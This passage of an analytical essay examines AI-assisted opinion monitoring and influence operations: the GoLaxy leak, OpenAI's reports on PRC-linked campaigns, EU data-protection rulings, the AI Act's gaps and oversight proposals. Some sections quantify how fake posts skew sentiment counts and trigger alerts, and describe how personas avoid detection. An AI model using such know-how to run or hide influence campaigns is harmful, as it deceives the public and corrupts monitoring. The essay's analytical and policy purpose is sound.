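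Fake accounts on a social network have a further handicap, because they have to write at roughly human length and speed to be believable. In the contest with the debaters, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached against it. Matching a coached debater would still be impressive, though, and software can do it in thousands of conversations at once.

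How many people see a post can depend more on the account's follower count than on the writing. OpenAI found that a group linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had used ChatGPT to write seven tweets from a single prompt. Six of them appeared on different X accounts. One got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

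### The GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy, a Beijing company that has sold public opinion monitoring since at least 2009, claimed to combine most of the steps in one system. In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to what looked like the company's internal files, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. An employee unhappy about pay and conditions appears to have leaked them. Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson published the 399 pages in a public archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*.

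The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) describes the company's claims about its "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro. The system would follow public debate and the arguments of influential people, then write and publish responses that supported the government. The company wrote that GoPro could already target people in real time and carry out "rapid counterattacks", but the evidence for these claims is limited.

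| What the files describe | Evidence of use or effect |
|---|---|
| Profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures | The files do not show how detailed the profiles are, and former US officials saw no evidence of a campaign in the United States |
| Identifying about 180,000 Twitter accounts during the dispute over Hong Kong's 2020 security law, and spreading messages that played down opposition to it | Unknown |
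| Recommending messages before Taiwan's 2024 election | The party that Beijing opposed kept the presidency but lost ground, and experts disagree about whether the effort helped |
| Using fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policy | Public opposition eventually forced the government to change the policy |

The files also do not make clear whether GoPro ever wrote and published propaganda automatically. Axios could not verify the documents, but its *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that GoLaxy had built its fake personas with tools including DeepSeek's reasoning model. Personas in the Taiwanese campaign cannot have used that model, because DeepSeek released it a year after the election. Most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

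GoLaxy denied that it was building a bot network or profiling people psychologically, and said it had done no work on Hong Kong or on elections. It said it was an independent business that mainly used open-source data. But its own website said that the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, had founded it, and after the *Times* contacted the company, it began to delete references to its national security work. Former US officials told the newspaper that American spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work for Chinese intelligence. This evidence undermines the company's claim of independence but does not show that its propaganda system worked.

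People who have studied the files disagree about how far the company got. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, write that GoLaxy uses its profiles to engage and manipulate people through adaptable AI personas. In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) finds signs in the same files that the company struggled to create fake personas on Facebook and was short of money. Each persona posts from one device, with a stable internet address and a fixed time zone, which makes personas harder to detect but more expensive to add. She concludes that most systems in the Chinese industry still depend on human operators. Her reading fits the evidence better, although the files are now several years old and LLMs have removed much of the cost of writing in foreign languages.

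### Fake commenters

OpenAI's 2026 reports describe campaigns that ran. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, also had it edit status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against critics in China and abroad. The status reports mentioned 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and more than 100 tactics.

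The user reported that one unit had published more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of the posts, or 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI found videos from the campaign against Takaichi that had no more than four views each. The user also reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of that campaign's accounts within days.

The operators may have been better at silencing people than at persuading them. They claimed to have provoked the dissident Hui Bo into angry replies on X and then filed thousands of complaints about those replies. They also claimed to have created dozens of accounts that looked like his, so that people searching for him would find the copies. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted Hui's account and that many lookalikes existed, but could not establish the reason for the restriction. A campaign like this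 needs to know who the critics are and what they post, so monitoring can help it even if nobody believes its propaganda.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two more groups. One, "Tech and Tariffs", made the request for a system to watch "key persons". It also asked ChatGPT for large batches of short, colloquial comments and for cartoons of Donald Trump that left out China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called the group's accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. The group also wanted assessments of how risky public opinion was after protests and incidents involving the police, so monitoring and commenting were part of the same job.

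The other group, "Data Center Bandwagon", came closer to the full cycle. Its operators posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They appear to have worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. In their work reports, they planned to test topics, formats and audiences repeatedly on Facebook and to combine ordinary posts with adverts.

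Neither group appears to have attracted much of an audience. Most of the "Tech and Tariffs" posts got little or no response, and OpenAI gave that campaign the lowest rating on a six-point scale of impact. OpenAI has a stake in both cases, because it depends on new data centres and accounts connected to the "Tech and Tariffs" group had spread false claims about its security. But its conclusion that the posts failed does not strengthen its warnings. A more serious limit is that OpenAI studies operations it has caught, and a campaign that passed for genuine opinion would be harder to find.

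### Fake posts in the count

A post that nobody reads can still distort a measurement of opinion, because monitoring software usually counts it anyway. Suppose that real people write $N$ posts about a subject and a share $\pi$ of them are critical. If an operator adds $F$ fake posts that are all supportive, the measured share of critical posts is

$$q = \frac{\pi N}{N+F}.$$

The damage depends on how much genuine discussion there is. The table assumes that 60% of genuine posts are critical and that the operator adds 500 supportive ones.

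| Genuine posts | Critical posts | All posts, including 500 fakes | Measured criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 1,500 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 100,000 | 60,000 | 100,500 | 59.7% |

In a local debate, 500 fake posts are enough to make the majority against the hospital closure look like a minority, but they hardly affect a national chart. A larger operation could distort that too. Beijing's high court wanted software that could publish 5,000 posts an hour. Two hours of uncritical posts at that rate, added to 10,000 genuine posts, would cut the measured share of criticism from 60% to 30%.

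Alerts are even easier to trigger. In WHO's EARS system, 300 fake posts would have been enough to set off an alert in a category that averaged 2,000 posts a week. Twenty fake accounts could supply the retweets that EMBERS required before it treated a tweet as a protest announcement.

Hand-labelling a sample does not correct for fake posts, because coders would rightly label them as supportive. The analyst has to remove the fake accounts, which is harder for outsiders, who usually see only profiles and posts, than for platforms, which can also see devices and internet addresses. Removing too many accounts creates another error by excluding genuine campaigners, who also post often and copy one another's slogans.

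Fake posts also distort the last step of the cycle, checking whether the campaign worked. An operator who counts the campaign's own posts will see criticism fall even if nobody has changed their mind, and a contractor who wants the contract renewed has little reason to exclude them. A real effect may be too small to detect. If people hand-label 1,000 genuine posts before a campaign and 1,000 after it, the measured change has a margin of error of about 4.4 points when opinion is evenly split. Hidden persuasion in the experiment by Velez and colleagues moved support by about 1 point.

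Facebook could detect an effect as small as one word in a thousand because it controlled what users saw and could compare them with a random control group. Someone running fake accounts usually has no such group, since anyone may come across the posts. Adverts are easier to test, because the buyer can show them in some areas and not in others.

The campaign may be most likely to mislead people who monitor opinion without knowing about it. Philadelphia's fusion centre collected hostile posts about data centres as evidence of a possible threat. There is no sign that these included posts from the Chinese group, but software searching for the subject could easily have picked those up too. ICE's planned count of negative references to itself has the same weakness. A foreign operator could raise the total at will, and a contractor who mistook a fake account for a real American's would open a file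 on a fictitious person.

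## Laws and limits on monitoring

In the United States, officials can generally read public posts without a warrant, and people who challenge the monitoring in court must show that it injured them. An EU agency, by contrast, may not collect personal data, even from public posts, unless a law authorises it to. In 2019 a regulator used this rule to stop a monitoring programme without anyone having to prove that it had harmed them.

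### The asylum agency's reports

The European Asylum Support Office (EASO) helped EU countries run their asylum systems. From 2017 its staff searched Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Twitter for posts about migration to Europe. They used keywords, often slang, in languages that migrants speak. EASO (2019), the agency's record of the programme, lists 12 languages, including Arabic, Pashto, Tigrinya and Hausa. The agency wanted to learn about new routes, smugglers' offers and "changes in sentiment" among groups that ranged from potential asylum seekers to human traffickers. It sent weekly reports to EU governments, the European Commission, the UN refugee agency and Interpol, according to EUobserver's *Data watchdog raps EU asylum body for snooping*.

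The European Asylum Support Office (EASO) said that its staff monitored social media by hand, reading the posts and translating them in their heads. In December 2018, soon after appointing its first data protection officer, it asked the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, for advice. The reply, *Formal consultation on EASO's social media monitoring reports* (2019), examines each provision that EASO thought might authorise the monitoring.

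| Provision | What it allows | Why the supervisor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9(3) of the agency's founding law | Analysing data on a sudden arrival of large numbers of people | The monitoring was permanent and did not depend on a sudden arrival |
| Article 2(2) | Supporting countries whose asylum systems are under pressure | It applies only under conditions set elsewhere in the law |
| Article 11 | Gathering information on asylum applications and asylum law | It does not extend to the mood of migrants and smugglers |
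| Article 4(2) of a planned new law | Analysing information from governments and named organisations | It was not yet in force, and social media is not such an organisation |

The supervisor also found that the programme could harm people whom the reports never named. One sample report said that the Arabic-speaking community had discussed a European version of Islam. A government could treat a whole group differently because of a sentence like that, and no member of the group could correct it by asking to see their own data. Another report said that 195 Nigerians had voluntarily gone home from Libya, a precise figure drawn from unverified posts. The agency insisted that its reports contained no personal data, but one of its own samples included email addresses and a phone number.

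The reports helped governments control travel that the people writing the posts had mostly wanted to make easier. The agency argued in its impact assessment that migrants could expect to be monitored because EU politicians had spoken publicly about abuse of the asylum system. The EDPS doubted that people posting in Hausa or Dari had heard those speeches.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) temporarily banned the European Asylum Support Office's social media monitoring reports. The agency dates the ban to 30 September 2019, and the supervisor's letter appeared on 14 November, according to the EDPS web entry *Social media monitoring reports* (2019). He did not reject monitoring in principle, and advised lawmakers to mention it explicitly in the agency's next founding law and to add safeguards. The agency, now the European Union Agency for Asylum, still listed the reports as subject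 to the temporary ban in September 2026.

### The same gap at the disease agency

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) had a better case for monitoring. Its software, epitweetr, searched Twitter for the names of diseases in four languages and counted tweets by subject and place. If a day's count exceeded a threshold based on the previous seven days, the software raised a signal. The agency was looking for outbreaks and had no interest in individual authors. It kept the original tweets for six months and after that kept only totals.

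The European Data Protection Supervisor found that no law clearly authorised the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) to collect tweets (EDPS, 2023). The ECDC's founding law requires it to identify threats to health, but nobody reading that law could have foreseen that the agency would collect their tweets. The EU's top court requires laws that interfere with privacy to be clear and precise, especially where the interference is serious. The ECDC's strategy papers could not provide the legal basis because the agency had written them itself.

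The supervisor did not ban this programme. He considered it less serious because it was a pilot that did not target individuals, and said that the agency could fill the gap for the time being by publishing detailed rules. By then epitweetr had stopped because Twitter had begun charging for access. It collected its last tweet on 19 April 2023, months before the ruling. The ECDC had asked for advice in July 2021.

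Both cases reached the supervisor because the agencies asked for advice after they had started monitoring. An agency that had not asked might have continued for much longer.

### Political opinions as sensitive data

The European Data Protection Supervisor applies a law written for EU institutions. Companies and most national authorities follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and police follow a separate directive. All three give special protection to data that reveal political opinions. Under the GDPR, an organisation may not process such data unless an exception applies.

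The exception that matters most for social media covers data that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves. The Court of Justice, the EU's top court, has ruled that this requires a clear and informed choice to show the information to everyone. Someone who writes on a public account that she opposes the health minister has probably made that opinion public. If she also writes that her brother opposes the minister, the exception does not cover her brother's opinion. It also does not cover a stance that software infers from the accounts she follows, and the court has ruled that data revealing such facts indirectly are protected too.

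Even when the exception applies, the organisation needs a separate legal basis for collecting the post. The EDPS treats reuse of a public tweet as a new operation that needs its own justification. A government can provide that basis by passing a law. These rules therefore do not forbid a state to monitor opinion, but they require it to say so openly in legislation that parliament debates and courts can review.

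The rules also apply to the institutions that write them. In September 2023, the European Commission ran adverts on X for its proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material, and used people's political views to choose who saw them. TechRadar's *Targeting citizens based on their political views is illegal* reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor found this illegal. The adverts are a small example of using data about people's opinions to influence opinion.

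The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but governments disagreed about its content and postponed a vote planned for 29 June 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### The AI Act and written text

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their purpose. It bans a few uses and classes others as high-risk, which brings duties such as keeping technical documentation and making human oversight possible. Most other uses face few obligations.

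The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition do not cover software that charts anger in written posts, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data from a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or walk. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* lists sentiment analysis of written text as an example of what the ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools does not cover. The ban applies to software that infers an employee's mood from how they strike the keys, but not to software that infers it from the words they type. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* gives the same interpretation of the guidelines.

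In 2025 Reuters quoted sources who said managers at the US Environmental Protection Agency had been told AI would search staff communications for hostility to Donald Trump or Elon Musk. The agency called the report "categorically false", according to Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025). A European employer who did this would not break the EU ban on emotion recognition at work, but would face stronger obstacles in data protection law and the high-risk rules for software that monitors workers' behaviour.

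The high-risk list has the same gap for emotions. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, so a use not on it is not high-risk, however worrying. The table applies the two sets of guidelines and the Act's list to kinds of monitoring that governments and companies have bought or proposed.

| System | Likely treatment under the AI Act |
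|---|---|
| Charting one person's anger from their posts | Not emotion recognition, because text is not biometric |
| Judging the mood of a concert crowd from faces and voices | High-risk |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime from their personality or profile alone | Banned |
| Profiling people during a criminal investigation | High-risk |
| Assessing the risk posed by people who want to enter or stay in a country | High-risk |
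| Targeting political adverts at voters | High-risk |
| Measuring opinion to inform the public, with no aim of influencing an election | Not high-risk |

The Act therefore regulates files on individuals, where errors do the most damage, more tightly than aggregate charts. A European police force that commissioned the services on ICE's list would probably face high-risk duties for the reports on individuals but none for the count of negative references. Hiring a contractor would not remove those duties, because the Act's high-risk list also covers systems used on an authority's behalf. Having an officer check each result would not remove them either, because the European Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as proof that a system is low-risk.

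The European ban on predicting crime does not apply to software that supports a human judgement already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, such as a suspect's messages about buying guns. ICE wants its contractor to look for "empathy" with violent groups only after it has identified a threat. A similar European system could probably avoid the ban if the original post really was a threat. If the post was a joke, those facts would be missing, but someone would have to recognise that it was a joke. The ban also does not cover forecasts about places, so it would not stop alerts about where a protest will be.

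Classification under the Act also depends on the purpose the supplier states for its product. A social listening platform sold for tracking brands is not high-risk. If a police force turns it into a profiling tool, the force takes on the supplier's duties, but outsiders may find it hard to find out.

### Later deadlines and national security

The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and breaking them can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect a week earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Cooley also gives 2 August 2030 as the date for systems intended for public authorities.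 The Act originally set that date for systems already on the market when the duties began, so an authority that buys monitoring software soon may have years before it must comply.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives as the reason for delay that the technical standards suppliers need to show compliance were late, as were the national bodies meant to check it. A supplier cannot easily prove that its classifier is accurate enough without an agreed way to measure accuracy, but the police have no equivalent reason to wait before using the software.

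The Commission's reading of the list isn't final either. It published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 for comment until 23 June. Such guidelines are not strictly binding but will influence regulators, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026).

The EU AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government agency or a private contractor runs them. The GDPR has a similar exclusion. According to eucrim, the Commission wants regulators to interpret the exclusions narrowly. Because the Act excludes only systems used "exclusively" for these purposes, it applies to police use of a system shared by an intelligence service. But the service decides in the first instance what counts as national security, and it could easily include a protest movement that blocks roads or power stations.

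### Britain's disinformation unit

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, though its data protection law still resembles the GDPR. In 2019 the government set up the Counter Disinformation Unit to follow false claims online, first around elections and then about Covid-19. The unit could report posts to platforms if it thought they broke the platforms' rules. In 2023 the government renamed it the National Security Online Information Team.

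Some of the people the unit had recorded found out by requesting the personal data it held on them, as anyone can under data protection law. In January 2023 the campaign group Big Brother Watch published *Ministry of Truth*, which drew on such requests. The files came from this unit and others in government. They contained criticism of pandemic policy, much of it ordinary political argument, by politicians, journalists and academics, including the Conservative MP David Davis and the columnist Peter Hitchens.

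The government answered that the units used public posts to understand trends in disinformation, and did not target individuals or stop anyone from debating. It also said that the disinformation unit did not refer posts by journalists or politicians to platforms. Both statements may be true. An analyst illustrating a trend will quote examples, and the most widely read ones come from well-known people. But the government still had a file linking a named critic to disinformation. The asylum agency likewise said it wanted only the general picture, but its reports also contained details of individuals.

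The new name affects accountability because calling the work national security gives officials stronger grounds to refuse the kind of requests that exposed it.

Intelligence agencies are harder still to check. Britain's freedom of information law does not apply to them, and they can refuse to confirm or deny that they hold a file on someone. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, pieces together their use of AI from leaks, procurement notices and public speeches. The group concludes that the agencies can probably analyse sentiment, map relationships and identify targets, and that the government keeps exempting them from rules it applies to others. It acknowledges that its evidence for sentiment analysis is indirect. The evidence shows that the agencies have the data, money and motive, but reveals little about how often they analyse lawful opinion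 at home.

### Rules set by AI companies

Model suppliers may have their own rules where the law leaves a gap. Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers from tracking a person's emotional state or communications without consent, and from identifying content for a government to censor. OpenAI's policy forbids profiling people to infer sensitive attributes. On this point, the companies' rules go further than the AI Act because they apply to text as well as faces.

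Company policies have less force than laws. A company can change its policy at any time or grant a government customer an exception, as Anthropic has done for foreign intelligence analysis. Company bans also don't prevent the use of models that anyone can download, like the one in the code of the Chinese monitoring tool.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026 tested whether such rules could bind a powerful customer. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked to keep two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon replied that mass surveillance was already illegal, that it had no interest in it, and that a supplier should not decide how the military uses what it buys.

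The disagreement over surveillance was mostly about what the law permits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that US agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone. If buying and analysing such data is lawful, a contract that permits all lawful purposes allows it, whatever the customer intends now. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) describes how an agency could use such data to match anonymous posts about a protest to people's names. The scenario is hypothetical, but Ball argues that a government could at least claim in court that existing law allows it.

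The administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic challenged both measures in court. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and after public criticism it amended the agreement with wording against domestic surveillance that mentioned commercially acquired data. The public cannot enforce that agreement, however. The Pentagon also had a point about suppliers, because voters can remove a government that misuses surveillance but have no say over a company's terms of service. That is a reason for Congress to settle the question, which it has not done.

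### Proposals and the failures they address

Most proposals for oversight respond to something that has already gone wrong.

| Proposal | Failure it would address | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish accuracy tests | ICE set no accuracy target for its contractor | Missed threats are hard to count |
| Ban scoring people's viewpoints | ICE asked for a count of negative references to itself | An agency can rename the score |
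| Keep totals without names | A chart of opinion and files on individuals come from the same table | Groups can still suffer |
| Set deletion dates | Old flags build up in a person's file | Copies survive in reports |
| Require independent audits | ICE let its contractor write its own quality control plan | Auditors need to know the system exists |
| Give notice and a right of appeal | Paigelynn Gonyea could not check the post that agents held against her | Notice can warn a real suspect |

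**Accuracy tests** can detect false alarms much more easily than missed threats. In the earlier example of a million posts, software flagged 10,089, of which 90 were real threats. An auditor who read 500 of the flagged posts, chosen at random, would find about four or five real threats and see that nearly all the flags were wrong. The software also missed 10 threats among the other 989,911 posts, and the auditor would have to read about 256,000 of those to have a 95% chance of finding even one. A better way to check for missed threats is to start with threats discovered by other means, such as those reported by the officers who received them, and count how many the software had flagged. An agency could publish the results of both tests without revealing any keywords.

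The best-developed American proposal, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026), asks Congress to bar any law enforcement agency that receives federal money from buying or using AI for sentiment analysis of whole populations' online speech. The ban would cover most local police forces as well as ICE. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, chose examples that should worry both parties: ICE's request for sentiment scores, and a covert US Postal Service programme that in 2021 followed posts on Parler and Telegram by right-wing opponents of lockdowns and 5G masts.

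The ban's wording would need to change, because an agency could replace "sentiment" with "stance" or "threat level" and carry on. The ban would also miss the State Department, which revokes visas but is not mainly a law enforcement agency. Brookings proposes a broader ban that would bar US agencies from using AI to monitor individuals' public statements at all. That would close these gaps, but it could also stop a relief agency from searching posts for people trapped by a flood. A rule based on purpose might work better. It could forbid agencies to record whether a person supports or opposes the government, an official or a policy, whatever the label is called, and leave them free to look for threats and calls for help.

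Keeping only totals would have suited the ECDC, and the supervisor asked it to consider whether it could make the tweets anonymous. An agency can hold itself to totals by deleting account names as soon as the software has counted the posts, and by refusing to report on groups below a minimum size. Without the names, it can't go back to an author, which is the purpose of deleting them. But the asylum agency's reports mostly described groups, and the supervisor still thought they could lead to discrimination. Totals protect an individual, such as the woman who complained about her hospital, better than they protect a small minority whose language the software handles poorly.

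**Deletion dates** limit how much the errors accumulate. Suppose that someone writes five harmless posts a week and the software wrongly flags 1% of them. If the chance is the same for every post, then after $n$ posts the probability that the person has at least one false flag is

$$1 - 0.99^{\,n}.$$

Suppose a person writes five harmless posts a week and a monitoring system wrongly flags 1% of them. If the agency deletes flags after 90 days, its file covers about 64 posts, and the probability that it contains at least one false flag is 47%. After five years without deletion, the file covers 1,300 posts. At least one false flag is then practically certain, and the expected number is 13. An officer who opens that file sees what looks like a pattern of suspicious posts, although the person has written only ordinary ones. People who are often sarcastic or who write in a dialect would collect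 false flags faster.

Deletion must cover everything that contains the data. The asylum agency promised to clear its browser history every week but kept the finished reports for five years, a period that its data protection officer said had "no particular significance".

Independent auditors need the power to act on what they find. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has that power, and his ban took effect without a lawsuit. MITRE, which scored the EMBERS protest forecasts, could measure errors but had no authority over what analysts did with a warning. ICE reserves the right to audit its contractor, but nobody outside ICE checks whether the work is justified. Auditors would also need a public register of monitoring systems, since the European cases depended on agencies coming forward. The AI Act requires suppliers to register most high-risk systems in an EU database. In November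 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this duty for suppliers who decide that their system qualifies as low-risk under an exemption, but lawmakers refused, according to Cooley.

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bill in Congress, would stop agencies from buying records from data brokers if they would otherwise need a court order to get them. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024, but the Senate did not. It targets purchases such as the browsing histories on ICE's list, and would limit the kind of analysis that Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about. Because it deals with data that are not public, it would not affect software that scores public posts.

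Notice and appeal would help people whom an agency has mistaken for someone dangerous. Telling everyone whose post a system collects is impossible in practice, as the ECDC pointed out about the tweets it collects. But an agency can notify a named person when it opens a file on them, because by then it has their address. The notice could wait until the investigation ends, and should include the post so that the person can show that it was a joke, a quotation or somebody else's.

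### Secrecy, speed and public posts

Agencies object that publishing how they monitor would help dangerous people avoid detection. This is a good reason to keep keywords and suspects' names secret, but a weaker one for hiding how often a system is wrong or how long it keeps data. ICE has already published the platforms it wants searched and the personal details it wants in each file. Where even the error rate is sensitive, an inspector with a security clearance can check it. Without any outside check, a programme can run for years with few results. After Edward Snowden's disclosures, Ball writes, the National Security Agency could point to only one case that its mass collection of data had helped to solve, a donation of $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabab.

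A more serious objection is that getting approval can take too long. A relief agency cannot wait for a parliament to act after an earthquake, and police cannot wait for a judge while someone is shooting. The answer is to agree the rules beforehand and review each use afterwards. In an emergency, an agency could search at once, keep a log, and delete what it collected unless an independent reviewer approves keeping it.

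Outside emergencies, saving time is not enough to justify monitoring. The ECDC argued that reading tweets by hand would be slower, less sensitive and more expensive than using epitweetr. The EDPS replied that the agency had to show that the software was essential, not just convenient or cheap. This standard is hard for a pilot to meet, because the purpose of a pilot is to find out whether the software helps. A fairer test would allow a short trial on limited data, with a fixed end date and a published result, and require proof of necessity before the trial becomes permanent. The EDPS was right, however, that the ECDC had not clearly explained what data it was collecting.

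Police officers may read public posts, including threats, just as they may read a newspaper. The most common objection to limits on monitoring, that the posts are already public, supports that much. It does not justify collecting every post, matching accounts to names, keeping the results for years and scoring each author's loyalty, which no ordinary reader does. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that until recently the police lacked the staff to do these things. Because such monitoring was too expensive to attempt, the law in many countries never had to forbid it.
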